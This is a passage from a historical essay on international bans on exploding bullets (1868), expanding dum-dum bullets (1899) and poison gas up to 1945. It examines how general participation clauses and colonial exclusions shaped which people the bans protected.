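The Russian army developed a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hitting something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 designers changed it to explode on hitting soft material as well, so it could burst inside a person. Russia did not want to use this bullet or let another country gain an advantage from it, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page on a Swedish legal site. Russia therefore proposed an international ban.

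That motive helps explain why an agreement among a limited group seemed good enough. Russia had most to fear from states that could copy the bullet, which were largely the industrial powers of Europe. People who could not make exploding bullets posed no such danger, so Russia had little self-interested reason to insist on protecting them.

The delegates explained their reasoning in the preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*:

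1. The progress of civilization should reduce the calamities of war as far as possible.
2. The only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
3. Disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve that aim.
4. Weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore contrary to "the laws of humanity".

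By this argument, a bullet that bursts inside a wounded man is inhuman whether or not his government has signed anything. Yet the preamble opens by describing an inquiry into wars "between civilized nations", and the promise that follows covers only wars among the parties.

The ban applied to both armies and navies, and covered exploding bullets as well as projectiles carrying "fulminating or inflammable substances". The 400-gram limit roughly separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, which armies intended to keep. The parties also reserved the right to reach further agreements as weapons improved, so that they could again balance "the necessities of war" against humanity.

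The Ottoman Empire and Persia both signed in 1868, so a century and a half after Puckle proposed special bullets for Turks, Turkish soldiers had a treaty right not to face one especially cruel kind of bullet. The parties also promised to invite other states to accede, which could have extended the ban to everyone, but most states never joined. lagen.nu lists 36 parties and Watts counts nineteen, and even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the world's states today.

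### When an outsider joins the war

The general participation clause made the boundary between parties and non-parties matter even to the parties. If A and B were parties at war with each other and C, a non-party, joined A, the Declaration would no longer prohibit A and B from using exploding bullets, even against each other.

| Who fires at whom | Before C joins | After C joins A |
|---|---|---|
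| A at B | Forbidden | Allowed |
| B at A | Forbidden | Allowed |
| B at C | Not at war | Allowed |
| C at B | Not at war | Allowed |

The text has no provision for reviving the ban between A and B if C makes peace before they do.

Supporters of the clause wanted no party to fight at a disadvantage. A narrower rule might have kept the ban between A and B, but on a shared battlefield B's riflemen would have had to change ammunition depending on which enemy army they faced. Hayashi connects such clauses with a broader idea of fairness. By the nineteenth century, states treated war as a lawful way to settle disputes, almost a form of litigation, and they expected both sides to follow the same rules.

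The Hague land-warfare convention of 1899 had a similar clause, which most later jurists regarded as a defect. In *戦争法秩序の誕生*, a Japanese study of how states drafted the convention, 黒崎 (Kurosaki) argues that the drafters, many of them soldiers and diplomats, did not believe that unwritten custom restrained anyone in battle. They would accept legal limits only if every belligerent had explicitly promised to observe the same ones. On this view, the clause made agreement possible, and there might have been no convention without it. The argument probably applies to 1868 too, since Russia told the 1899 conference that it wanted the kind of agreement reached at St Petersburg.

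The objection is that a belligerent can escape the rule by bringing in an outsider. A could lawfully use exploding bullets against B once a state that never signed the Declaration joined the war on A's side. That ally need not contribute much, since the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Kurosaki cites, held that the Hague clause took effect however unimportant the newcomer's part in the war. B would also be free to use the bullets, so A would gain most if it had stockpiled them, which the Declaration did not forbid, and B had not.

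The more likely danger was that an outsider would join a war for reasons unrelated to the ban and end it as a side effect. A government would probably not widen a war merely to use a better rifle bullet. The same problem became serious for the Hague rules in the First World War. The drafters may well have needed the clause to get any agreement, but it also meant the ban could easily lapse.

Later jurists tried to limit the damage by appealing to customary law. If a treaty merely writes down a rule that already binds everyone, suspending the treaty leaves the rule in force. lagen.nu describes the 1868 Declaration as confirming an existing customary rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. If so, C's entry frees A and B from the 400-gram limit but not from the older rule. A bullet designed to burst inside a man would probably still break that rule.

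Kurosaki doubts that such customs mattered much to the people who fought. In a speech in 1900, the French jurist Arthur Desjardins described a commander who dismissed international law as rules invented by lawyers and denied that they bound him. Desjardins replied by pointing out that the commander's own government had now signed, not by defending custom.

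## The ban on expanding bullets, from the 1890s to today

In the 1880s armies began to replace their large lead bullets with smaller, faster ones in a hard metal jacket. The new bullets flew farther and straighter, but they often made small, clean wounds that left a man able to fight. British forces in India altered their bullets to cause worse wounds. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned such bullets in a declaration that, like the one of 1868, bound its parties only in wars among themselves.

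### A bullet for colonial war

The standard British rifle bullet of the 1890s, the .303-inch Mark II, had a jacket that completely covered its lead core, so it usually kept its shape when it hit someone. An expanding bullet has bare lead or a hollow at the tip. On impact the soft lead spreads and may break up, which widens the wound and releases more of the bullet's energy inside the body. Expanding bullets contain no explosive, so British officers argued that the 1868 ban did not cover them.

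*Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence* (Garibian, 2022) describes how British army doctors built the case against the Mark II. In April 1895 one of them watched six riflemen execute a bound prisoner and noted that the bullets drilled through bone without fracturing it. He called the rifle "very humane" but doubted that it would stop a "savage" charge. Doctors with that year's expedition to Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, reported that men hit by the bullet could walk a long way for treatment. This evidence was skewed because the Chitralis carried off their dead, so the doctors saw only survivors.

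The superintendent of the ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then tested standard bullets, with their tips filed off, on two bullocks. The "dum-dum" bullet is named after the factory.

Officers blamed the Mark II's poor performance on their enemies' race, though the bullet itself was probably at fault. They thought Asian and African fighters felt less pain than Europeans, or were too fanatical to notice it. But an English newspaper reported in 1899 that Boers, white settlers in southern Africa, also failed to notice until long afterwards that they had been shot with the same type of rifle.

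Major General Walker, who wanted an expanding bullet for India, wrote in December 1895 that armies should not use one in "civilised warfare". But the idea spread beyond India. Factories in Britain made a hollow-nosed version, the Mark IV, which became the regulation bullet of the British garrison in South Africa.

### Tests on a different bullet

Paul von Bruns, a professor of surgery at Tübingen, fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the results. In April 1898 he told German surgeons that using the dum-dum was "brutally inhumane". But he seems to have tested a soft-nosed German Mauser bullet rather than the dum-dum. Alex Ogston, a British surgeon, pointed out that von Bruns's bullet had lost about a centimetre of its jacket, whereas the dum-dum's core was bare for only two or three millimetres.

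The tests therefore could not show how bad a dum-dum wound was, but the bullet's makers had set out to make wounds worse. W. F. Stevenson, an army surgeon who defended the dum-dum, conceded that it tore a more ragged track through flesh when it broke up.

Newspapers printed graphic pictures of dum-dum wounds. Abbenhuis (2026) argues in *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, a chapter of her history of the dum-dum, that the resulting outrage helped to justify the ban. The outrage was selective, since other armies' jacketed bullets could also do terrible damage, and some were heavier and faster than the British one.

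Some of the bullet's opponents accepted Walker's distinction. Friedrich von Esmarch, an eminent surgeon at Kiel, used von Bruns's results to urge the delegates at The Hague to ban expanding bullets. Yet he mainly feared their use in European wars, and thought the bullets "perhaps, excusable" against "fanatical barbarians" who ignored international law and gave no quarter. According to Ogston, von Bruns also took care not to condemn the dum-dum in wars against "barbarous races". The two Germans almost entirely agreed with Walker about whom a ban should protect, though they disagreed with him about whether Britain's bullet was a scandal.

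### The vote at The Hague

The Russian programme for the 1899 conference did not include bullets. A Swiss delegate raised them, and the Dutch general den Beer Poortugael said his government had told him to demand a ban on the dum-dum. Few armies apart from Britain's used such bullets in combat, so most governments could support a ban with little effect on their own forces.

Major General Sir John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, defended expanding bullets. He argued that a "civilised" soldier who has been shot knows he is wounded and goes to find a doctor, while a "fanatical barbarian" keeps running and "may have cut off your head" before anyone can explain the rules to him.

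Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, replied that both enemies were men and deserved the same treatment. He called Ardagh's distinction contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The Belgian chairman, Auguste Beernaert, said he believed the meeting wanted no distinction between enemies. Only Britain voted against the ban at this stage.

Ardagh tried again with a prepared speech, in which he said that most of the enemy who escaped from the battle of Omdurman, in Sudan in 1898, had been hit by small British bullets. The example was awkward because several British battalions had used the expanding Mark IV bullet at Omdurman and reported on it favourably, as the War Office minister George Wyndham soon told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 July 1899 vol 74 cc687-8*).

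The United States now took Britain's side, for different reasons. Captain William Crozier wanted to ban any bullet that wounded more cruelly than was necessary to put a man out of action, instead of one type of construction. He argued that:

1. a future rifle with a much smaller bore might need a bullet that expanded in a controlled way;
2. a ban on one design could lead armies to adopt a crueller one;
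3. the conference was condemning a bullet that a "civilized nation" used without having seen evidence against it.

Other delegates answered that a general rule would be too vague to work. The full conference adopted the specific ban by twenty-two votes to two, with Portugal abstaining.

The final text did not match what Raffalovich and Beernaert had said. Although delegates had refused to limit the ban to wars between "civilized" peoples, the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* bound its parties only in wars with each other, and it also had a general participation clause. Colonized peoples could not sign, so for them the result was much the same. Some delegates were also less high-minded in private. A Dutch delegate remarked that his country's army preferred fully jacketed bullets against its own "savages" because they went through stockades.

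### What Britain wanted the bullet for

Historians have usually accepted Ardagh's explanation that Britain refused because of its colonial wars. Scott Keefer, a historian who studied the diplomatic correspondence, thinks the colonial argument hid a wish to use expanding bullets in Europe.

Keefer argues that if Britain had cared only about colonial wars, it would have had no reason to refuse the declaration in 1899. It could have signed and continued to fire dum-dums at colonial subjects, who gained no rights from the declaration. Britain had accepted the same arrangement in 1868 and had itself insisted on limiting that ban to the parties. Ardagh came close to admitting this in a memorandum. He wrote that he would have accepted the new ban as a supplement to the 1868 one, which left out "savage warfare", except that he doubted whether the existing British bullet was good enough for "civilized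 warfare" too.

This is strong evidence that Britain wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets in Europe, and the Mark IV's place in general service is consistent with that. Keefer is less convincing when he calls the refusal inexplicable on any other view, because a treaty can embarrass a government even in wars it does not cover. Hansard records that on 5 June 1899, during the conference, an MP asked whether Britain would stop using the dum-dum against "semi-civilised or savage people" as well as against the conference's members. Keefer accepts that Britain may have feared this kind of pressure, but he gives it less weight. Ardagh raised the difference between the dum-dum and von Bruns's bullet at the conference, although Keefer says he kept quiet about it because British stocks at home resembled von Bruns's bullet.

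Garibian thinks the colonial argument was sincere and that Ardagh dropped it because other delegates would not accept it. The letters from India support her view, since officers there had asked for a frontier bullet years before Britain had to defend one at The Hague. Abbenhuis also describes a British publicity campaign defending the bullet's use, particularly against colonial enemies. Both motives could have been real, especially if the army expected to use one type of bullet everywhere.

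### One bullet or two

J. B. Hamilton and Arthur E. Barker, two British defenders of the dum-dum bullet, argued that if soldiers may fire it at "black" men, "it cannot be wrong" to fire it at "white" ones. They saw only one alternative, giving troops a different weapon for "savage" enemies, and considered it absurd.

The moral part of this argument works just as well in reverse. If it is wrong to shoot a European with such a bullet, it is also wrong to shoot an Afghan with it. Raffalovich took roughly this position. Hamilton had also given a reason to treat the two differently, writing in 1898 that a wounded white man had usually had enough, while the "savage, like the tiger", went on fighting.

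An army with one standard cartridge must either carry the banned bullet into wars where the ban applies or do without it in wars where the ban does not. Sharing a supply chain therefore makes a partial ban unstable, and the ban can either collapse or expand to protect outsiders. I think the outcome depends mainly on whether the government would be harmed more by losing the weapon's advantage against outsiders or by being caught using it on insiders.

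Hamilton and Barker exaggerated the difficulty of keeping two kinds of bullet. India had its own factory, far from those in Britain, and the army was used to changing ammunition. The .303 round went through ten official changes in its first twenty years, according to *Over a century of service*, a history presented at an Australian military medicine conference in 2001. The difficulty came when troops moved from one kind of war to another, or when a garrison supplied for colonial war faced an enemy the public regarded as civilized.

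### Why the bullets left South Africa

In the summer of 1899 Britain was preparing for a possible war with the two Boer republics, and for a while its supply chain was heading toward collapse. On 13 July Wyndham said that if the army sent machine guns to South Africa, Mark IV ammunition would go with them (Hansard). Two days later the army told its commander there to use only the solid Mark II for mobilization.

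The immediate reason was probably a series of accidents. That month the Mark IV had failed at the rifle ranges at Bisley, in England, and an MP cited a report in The Times that it tended to expand before leaving the rifle. Wyndham first blamed soft metal and dirty rifles. On 24 July he announced that troops abroad would use the Mark IV only for practice. He attributed this decision to the technical inquiry and said the government would not act on the discussions at The Hague until it had its delegate's final report (Hansard, 24 July 1899).

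On 17 October, shortly after war broke out, the army ordered its commander to send home all his Mark V ammunition as well, Wyndham later told MPs (Hansard, 3 April 1900). If accidents with the Mark IV had been the army's only concern, it could have fought with the Mark V, another expanding bullet, which Wyndham named as the Mark IV's replacement (Hansard, 15 February 1900). The army may have distrusted both, but the government probably also wanted to avoid using a bullet that almost every power had just condemned. Hardly any British newspaper defended the dum-dum during the war, and the Daily Mail praised the return to the older bullet.

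No treaty required this restraint, because Britain had not signed the declaration and the Boer republics had not been at the conference. Britain gave white opponents outside the treaty a protection they had no legal right to, so in practice it followed the distinction that Ardagh had drawn and the delegates had rejected.

The restraint was not perfect. On 23 March 1900 Wyndham told the Commons that the troops had never used the Mark IV in the war, according to Hansard. Eleven days later an Irish MP asked whether the besieged garrison at Mafeking had any other ammunition, and Wyndham could not say, because the War Office could not communicate with the garrison's commander. A German Red Cross surgeon came home with a full collection of British expanding bullets, although doctors found wounds from such bullets very rare.

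By 1901 the government had gone further than Ardagh's boundary, announcing that it would give up the dum-dum and return to the Mark II in India too. A senior officer there asked it to reconsider, promising to use expanding bullets only against "savage tribes under no organised Government". He was asking for the old exception for outsiders, which the government had decided to drop by using one bullet for everyone. Garibian warns that practice in distant parts of the empire may have lagged behind official statements. Still, people whom no treaty protected stood to gain from a ban that the government had not joined.

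### From the 1907 accession to the First World War

Britain formally joined the ban on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). A new Liberal government wanted a reputation for supporting arms control, and the army no longer planned to use expanding bullets. Britain's military delegates had recommended joining only if every other country did, because they feared meeting an enemy with more effective ammunition. The government joined anyway, while the United States stayed out. The American delegation tried to reopen the question by proposing a general ban like Crozier's, but the chairman ruled that it was not on the programme.

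A change in bullet design had already begun to make the ban less important. France, Germany, Russia and finally, in 1911, Britain adopted pointed bullets. 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), an encyclopedia article by Paul Cornish, explains that such a bullet is heavier at the back and stays point-first only because it spins. Inside a body it often tumbles, and it can do more damage than a dum-dum. Crozier had warned that banning one construction might lead to a crueller one. He was partly right, although armies chose the pointed shape because it flew better, and few people understood its effect on flesh.

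When war began in 1914, soldiers and doctors often mistook wounds from tumbling bullets for dum-dum wounds, and each side accused the other of breaking the law. Germany complained, with some justification, that Britain had issued a flat-nosed revolver bullet that expanded. Britain quickly withdrew that bullet from the front but kept other revolver bullets that were also likely to expand. Germany also claimed, falsely, that British rifles had a device for snapping the tips off bullets. Several armies fired old unjacketed lead bullets, which expanded on impact but which governments accepted as lawful. The Allies accused Austria-Hungary of firing exploding bullets, meant for finding the range, at Serbian soldiers.

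The accusations were partly propaganda, but they show that governments thought the label would hurt the accused. *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (Abbenhuis, 2026) describes "dum-dum" as a word people used to mark someone as an enemy or a criminal. A country could make that accusation whether or not the treaty applied.

The declaration probably stopped applying during the First World War, under its own terms. The United States had never joined it, so American entry in 1917 should have released all the parties, if no other state's entry had done so already. A similar problem had troubled the French in 1870, when Baden, which had not ratified the 1868 ban, fought on Prussia's side. Yet no army seems to have adopted expanding rifle bullets after 1917, and pointed bullets gave armies little reason to do so.

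### The present law

*Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), part of a large ICRC study of customary law, concludes that the ban now binds all states in wars between states and in civil wars. Only 34 states ever joined the 1899 declaration, 28 of them early in the twentieth century, so the conclusion rests on military manuals, national laws and official statements, including those of many states that never joined. Finabel (2026), a European land forces organization, still treats the declarations of 1868 and 1899 as the two treaties that deal specifically with bullets.

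The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made using expanding bullets a war crime in wars between states. In 2010 a conference of its members extended the crime to civil wars, which include the kind of fighting that empires had called rebellion. The customary rule also has no exception for fighting tribes without a government, the use for which the officer had wanted to keep expanding bullets.

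The United States disagrees. Its military's law of war manual says customary law contains no separate ban on expanding bullets, and allows them unless their designers meant them to cause unnecessary injury. A government review in 2013 reached the same conclusion. The manual cites Crozier's complaint that the conference condemned the bullet without evidence, and its interpretation of the war crime in the Rome Statute is just as narrow. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck had called American practice ambiguous and possibly the only exception, but it has been hard to call it ambiguous since 2013.

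Police forces and hunters still use expanding bullets, though Abbenhuis notes that this became common only after the 1899 ban. An expanding bullet stops someone quickly and is less likely to pass through him into a bystander. Hamilton and Barker had praised the dum-dum on similar grounds, saying that it would injure one man where a jacketed bullet might injure several. Oddly, police officers may shoot fellow citizens with a type of bullet that soldiers may not use against a foreign enemy. Whether the ban applies now depends on whether there is an armed conflict, and no longer on whether the victim is considered civilized or his government signed the agreement.

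### How much the bullet mattered

The ban on expanding bullets has widened, and there is little evidence that it eroded. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2011) suggests that the treaty could be called effective, because it found no proof of any alleged violation. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because ordinary bullets can also tumble or break up, so a surgeon often cannot tell from a wound whether someone broke the rule. French doctors had the same trouble in 1870 and 1871, when ricochets and soft lead explained many wounds that soldiers blamed on exploding bullets.

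Ardagh thought the 1868 ban had held because exploding bullets never became important to tactics, and that a ban on a new weapon could succeed only if it did not change who won wars. If he was right, the fact that the 1899 ban lasted suggests that the dum-dum was less necessary than he told the conference. Most armies gave up nothing by accepting the 1899 ban, and from 1911 Britain had a pointed bullet that could do as much harm as the dum-dum.

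The expanding bullet's modest value explains well why other powers accepted the ban, but in Britain's case public condemnation and the convenience of a single bullet seem to have mattered too. Britain began withdrawing its expanding bullets about a decade before it adopted the pointed one, despite objections from officers who believed their men's lives depended on the expanding type. The temptation to use expanding bullets remains, since some American soldiers have more recently complained that their standard rifle round works badly at close range.

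The case is also evidence that a ban can leave outsiders unprotected and still hold. But it shows how that gap could cause a ban to fail, since a bullet that officers had justified for frontier wars was standard issue in South Africa within a few years. If war with the Boers had begun a few months earlier, before the accidents at Bisley and the vote at The Hague, British troops would probably have entered it with the Mark IV.

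## Poison gas, 1899 to 1945

The 1899 Hague conference that banned expanding bullets also banned gas shells, on nearly the same terms. The gas ban failed among its own members in 1915, but its 1925 successor held among most of the same states on the European battlefields of the Second World War. Both bans protected only the states that had joined them. That limit cannot by itself explain why one ban collapsed and the other did not, though it may help explain whom armies gassed between the world wars.

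### What the 1899 ban covered

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as reproduced by the ICRC, barred its parties from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Armies could still release gas by other means, or fire gas shells that also served another purpose. Like the bullet declaration, it applied only in wars among parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the war. Parties had to give a year's notice to withdraw.

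Nobody had yet used such a shell. The same conference adopted a rule against poison and poisoned weapons without discussion but argued at length about gas. Zanders traces the difference to a change in vocabulary. "Poison" had come to suggest natural toxins and a primitive past, while asphyxiating gases came from the laboratories and factories of advanced countries. These gases could therefore be treated as falling outside an old rule that almost everyone accepted.

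Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to agree. According to *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969), he objected that gas shells were not yet a practical weapon and thought gas as humane as other ways of fighting. Britain then declined too, because without the United States there was no consensus, and joined only in 1907. The British note of accession (UK Foreign Office, 1907) quotes the promise without the word "sole", which later became part of Germany's defence.

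### Whether the ban still applied in April 1915

If any state at war by the spring of 1915 had not joined the declaration, the general participation clause had already released the belligerents.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Germany, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia and Belgium ratified in September 1900 and Japan a month later. Serbia, listed under Yugoslavia, followed in 1901, and the Ottoman Empire and Britain joined in 1907. Montenegro, which entered the war in August 1914, appears in the table only through a declaration of succession in 2007. Bunn, however, counts 27 parties, including every state at the 1899 conference except the United States. That would include Montenegro, since the *Convention between the United States of America and Certain Powers*, another treaty from the conference, names its prince among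 the contracting parties.

According to the Dutch record, Japan ratified the 1899 Hague gas declaration on 6 October 1900, and Bunn's count agrees. Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* instead lists Japan with the United States as the major powers that never ratified it. If Mattox were right, Japan's entry into the war in August 1914 would have released everyone from the declaration eight months before the first big gas attack.

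Italy, Bulgaria, Portugal and Romania, which joined the war in 1915 and 1916, were also parties. The United States was not, and it declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917 (U.S. State Department, *Severance of diplomatic relations between the United States and Germany*). Under the treaty's terms, the ban lapsed that day. One could argue that it lapsed in June 1916, when the Arab rulers of the Hejaz rose against the Ottomans, but both dates came more than a year after armies had begun using lethal gas.

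The general participation clause suspended the ban only after both sides had stopped observing it, so the clause did not cause the failure. As a result of the suspension, the declaration no longer bound anyone by July 1917, when Germany introduced mustard gas, which caused a great many of the war's later gas injuries.

### How German lawyers defended Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, released 150 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders in their front line and let it drift toward French positions, as Jones describes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, later explained that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches. Gas seemed likely to work against them without overloading German industry.

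Both sides had already tested the limits of the ban. The French had fired tear gas rifle grenades since August 1914, and the Germans had fired irritant shells at the British in October and at the Russians in January 1915, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Gas warfare*. None of these weapons worked well. France held that its grenades fell outside the declaration because tear gas was neither "asphyxiating" nor "deleterious".

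German lawyers said little about this during the war. The legal historian Miloš Vec, who surveys their writings in a chapter of Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017), found no article on the gas attack in the main German journal of international law. No known document shows whether legal doubts affected the decision to use gas. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the gas programme, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the legal position himself and found no violation.

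The full defence came mostly after 1918, and its parts did not fit together very well:

- The chlorine came from cylinders, and the declaration covered only projectiles.
- Later gas shells also threw fragments or served to disable the enemy, so spreading gas was not their "sole object".
- Gas was not "poison" within the separate Hague rule on land warfare, and it did not cause unnecessary suffering.
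- France had used gas first, which made Ypres a reprisal.
- The Hague agreements did not apply in this war at all.

The argument about cylinders is the best of these as a reading of the text. It fits what the delegates wanted much less well, and it could not cover the gas shells that Germany fired later. Vec points out that anyone who claims a reprisal concedes that the rule was in force, since a reprisal answers someone else's breach. The reprisal claim also treats French tear gas as equivalent to a cloud of chlorine. The claim that the agreements did not apply is wrong for the gas declaration before April 1917. It had more force for the 1907 convention on land warfare, which had a similar clause and had never been ratified by Serbia, among others. But the rule against poison was older than the convention, and many jurists thought it bound everyone as custom.

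Germany used gas against other parties to the declaration, probably hoping to end a stalemate, and defended this with a narrow reading of the text. None of its arguments depended on who the victims were. German lawyers did not claim that the French and British had lost their standing as civilized nations, or that the declaration protected some parties less than others. German troops also had not grown used to gas by using it against outsiders first. The case is good evidence for the view that weapons bans fail when the weapon looks useful enough.

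The other states bound by the ban did not defend it very hard either. The British commander, Sir John French, reported that the attack broke the commitments Germany had made at The Hague, and the Archbishop of Canterbury urged his government not to retaliate with gas. Vec found no official protest from France, whose government and army were more concerned with catching up. When the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, the Allies called their own use of it a reprisal.

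Estimates of gas casualties range from half a million (Jones) to about 1.29 million (Mattox). Mattox puts the survival rate at roughly 93 percent. For years, defenders of gas cited such figures as proof that it was humane.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from making or importing poison gas but did not ban the victors from doing so, although its wording presented the use of gas as already prohibited.

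At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee on gas proposed legalizing its use against military targets and protecting only civilian centres. The United States blocked the proposal, as Zanders recounts. The five main naval powers instead signed a treaty that condemned gas warfare, bound the signatories "between themselves" and invited "all other civilized nations" to join. The treaty never came into force because France disliked its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

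In 1925 states met at Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and the American delegation proposed controls on exporting chemical weapons. Countries without much chemical industry objected because an export ban would have left them unable to retaliate against a neighbour that could make its own gas. They therefore had reason to prefer a rule against using it. Delegates made the gas article from Washington the core of a new agreement, and Poland, worried about Soviet Russia, persuaded them to add bacteriological weapons.

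The resulting Geneva Protocol had no general participation clause, but its parties still agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract. It did not restrain a party fighting a non-party, a colony or an insurgent group, and if one side violated it, the other was free to reply in kind.

France, the first state to ratify, attached the reservation discussed earlier, and many others copied it. Bunn thinks the French statement that the Protocol bound France only toward other parties added nothing, because the treaty already said so. The part about retaliation mattered more, and NTI sums up the combined effect as a ban on first use among parties. States could still make and store gas, and they had good reason to, because the threat of retaliation was their only means of enforcement.

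The Protocol gained members quickly in Europe. The Soviet Union, which had not attended the conference, joined in April 1928, two days after Italy. Germany followed in 1929 and Britain in 1930. Japan and the United States, both industrial powers, stayed out. Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service organized veterans, chemists and the chemical industry against it, and supporters withdrew it from the Senate when they seemed to lack the votes.

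### Where armies used gas between the wars

In the clearest cases of gas warfare between the world wars, the side attacked could not retaliate with gas. The legal positions and the evidence differ considerably from case to case.

| War | Attacker's treaty position | Target's treaty position | Use of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in Iraq, 1920 to 1922 | Party to the 1899 declaration | Rebels without a state | Disputed, probably none |
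| Spain in the Rif, 1921 to 1927 | Party to the 1899 declaration; signed the Protocol in 1925 but ratified in 1929 | Rebels without a recognized state | Yes |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935 to 1936 | Party to both | Party to both | Yes |
| Japan in China, 1937 to 1945 | Party to the 1899 declaration; signed the Protocol but did not ratify | Party to both | Yes |

In a 1919 memorandum, Winston Churchill wrote that he was "strongly in favor of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes". British officers had drawn the same distinction between enemies for the dum-dum bullet. Mattox considers the memorandum often misquoted and notes that Churchill also argued for gases that would cause terror and inconvenience without lasting harm. When Iraqis rebelled against British rule in 1920, Churchill authorized the army to use gas there.

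The historian R. M. Douglas examined in 2009 whether British forces had used gas in Iraq, and Airminded's *A question answered* (2009) sets out his findings. The only document supporting the claim that they had is a 1921 letter in which an Air Ministry official wrote that the army had used tear gas. Others disputed this at the time, inquiries in Iraq found nothing, and the ministry withdrew the claim. The gas shells had arrived too late for the revolt. Churchill approved the transfer of gas bombs to the air force in late 1921, but the negotiations in Washington pushed Britain into a policy of no first use. Oneindia's *British forces did not use chemical weapons on Iraqis in the 1920s* (2009) reports that Douglas traced the first flat assertion of British use to a 1986 essay.

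Scottish Left Review's *Gassing the past* rejects Douglas's conclusion and suggests that it served to protect British and American policy after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Douglas has the better case, because the article argues about motive and supplies no document or witness. His findings still show that a minister was willing to gas people he considered uncivilized. They also show that a late delivery and a conference, neither connected with the rebels' rights, helped prevent it.

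Spain used gas against Berber rebels in the Rif, the mountains of northern Morocco. After a catastrophic defeat in 1921, the Spanish army acquired gas with German technical help, and its aircraft dropped mustard gas on villages and markets until the war ended in 1927. No reliable count of the victims exists. Spain was not yet bound by the Geneva Protocol, which it ratified only on 22 August 1929, though the campaign is sometimes treated as a violation. Earlier ratification would not have protected the rebels, because their republic was not a party and no major power recognized it as a state. The 1899 declaration did not protect them either. The campaign was therefore the kind of conduct that a prohibition covering only an in-group permits.

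### Ethiopia joins and Italy attacks

Ethiopia, by contrast, had become an insider. On 9 August 1935, with an Italian army gathering on its borders, it joined the 1899 declaration, and on 18 September it acceded to the Geneva Protocol. Italy, a party to both, invaded on 3 October. From late December its aircraft attacked Ethiopian troops and civilians with mustard gas, first in bombs and later also as a spray. Mustard gas is a liquid that burns skin, and many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot and had no protection from it.

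Estimates of how much gas Italy used in Ethiopia run to several hundred tonnes. An often repeated figure of 15,000 gas casualties among Ethiopian troops comes from a Soviet estimate and is hard to check. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, part of an online history of chemical warfare, counts the Italian attacks among the first breaches of the Geneva Protocol.

Italy defended itself with two arguments that were hard to reconcile. Before the invasion, it told the League of Nations that Ethiopia was a barbarous country that practised slavery and did not deserve its membership. This was a fairly clear attempt to reclassify a member as an outsider by applying the old standard of civilization. When Italy later had to answer for the gas, it claimed a right of reprisal, accusing Ethiopian troops of mutilating prisoners and firing dum-dum bullets. By claiming that right, Italy accepted that the law of war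 applied between the two countries. The Protocol's text and the usual reservations tied retaliation to an enemy's use of gas or germs, so even true accusations about bullets would have been a poor excuse.

The League had acted quickly on the invasion. Its Council found in October 1935 that Italy had gone to war in violation of the League's Covenant, and members imposed economic sanctions in November. The sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. The League did much less about the gas. In April 1936 the Council reminded both governments that they were parties to the Protocol but added no penalty. The emperor Haile Selassie described the spraying to the League's Assembly on 30 June, after his capital had fallen. Members ended the sanctions in July.

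Ethiopia's accession had therefore given it a legal right but no means of enforcing it. The Protocol set up no inspectors and obliged no other party to help a victim. States with their own gas could enforce the ban by threatening to retaliate, but Ethiopia had neither gas nor an ally willing to use it.

### China and the 1899 declaration

Japan secretly began making poison gas in 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, and its forces used gas extensively in China. Herbert Bix, a biographer of Emperor Hirohito, counts 375 uses in the battle for Wuhan alone, between August and October 1938. Casualty figures for the whole war vary too widely to be very useful.

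Because Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, China's membership in it gave no protection. But both countries had ratified the 1899 declaration, and for more than four years after full-scale war began in July 1937, no outside state formally joined them as a belligerent. During that time, the declaration should have forbidden Japan to fire shells whose sole object was to spread gas. When the United States entered the war as China's ally in December 1941, the general participation clause would have ended even that protection.

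There is little sign that Japanese commanders considered this. The Allied prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial cited the 1899 declaration in their indictment, as Bunn notes, but the judgment did not deal with the charge and nobody was punished for using gas. The historian Yuki Tanaka alleged that the American government knew of the attacks and covered them up, according to the Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. He speculated that the government wanted to learn from Japan's research on germ warfare.

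Japan was much more careful elsewhere. In July 1940, Hirohito approved a request to authorize gas for the army in southern China. A year later, when the war spread into French Indochina, the army's chief of staff expressly prohibited gas there. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) attributes the difference to concern that Western nations could retaliate if Japan used gas on them.

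### Why gas stayed off the battlefields of Europe

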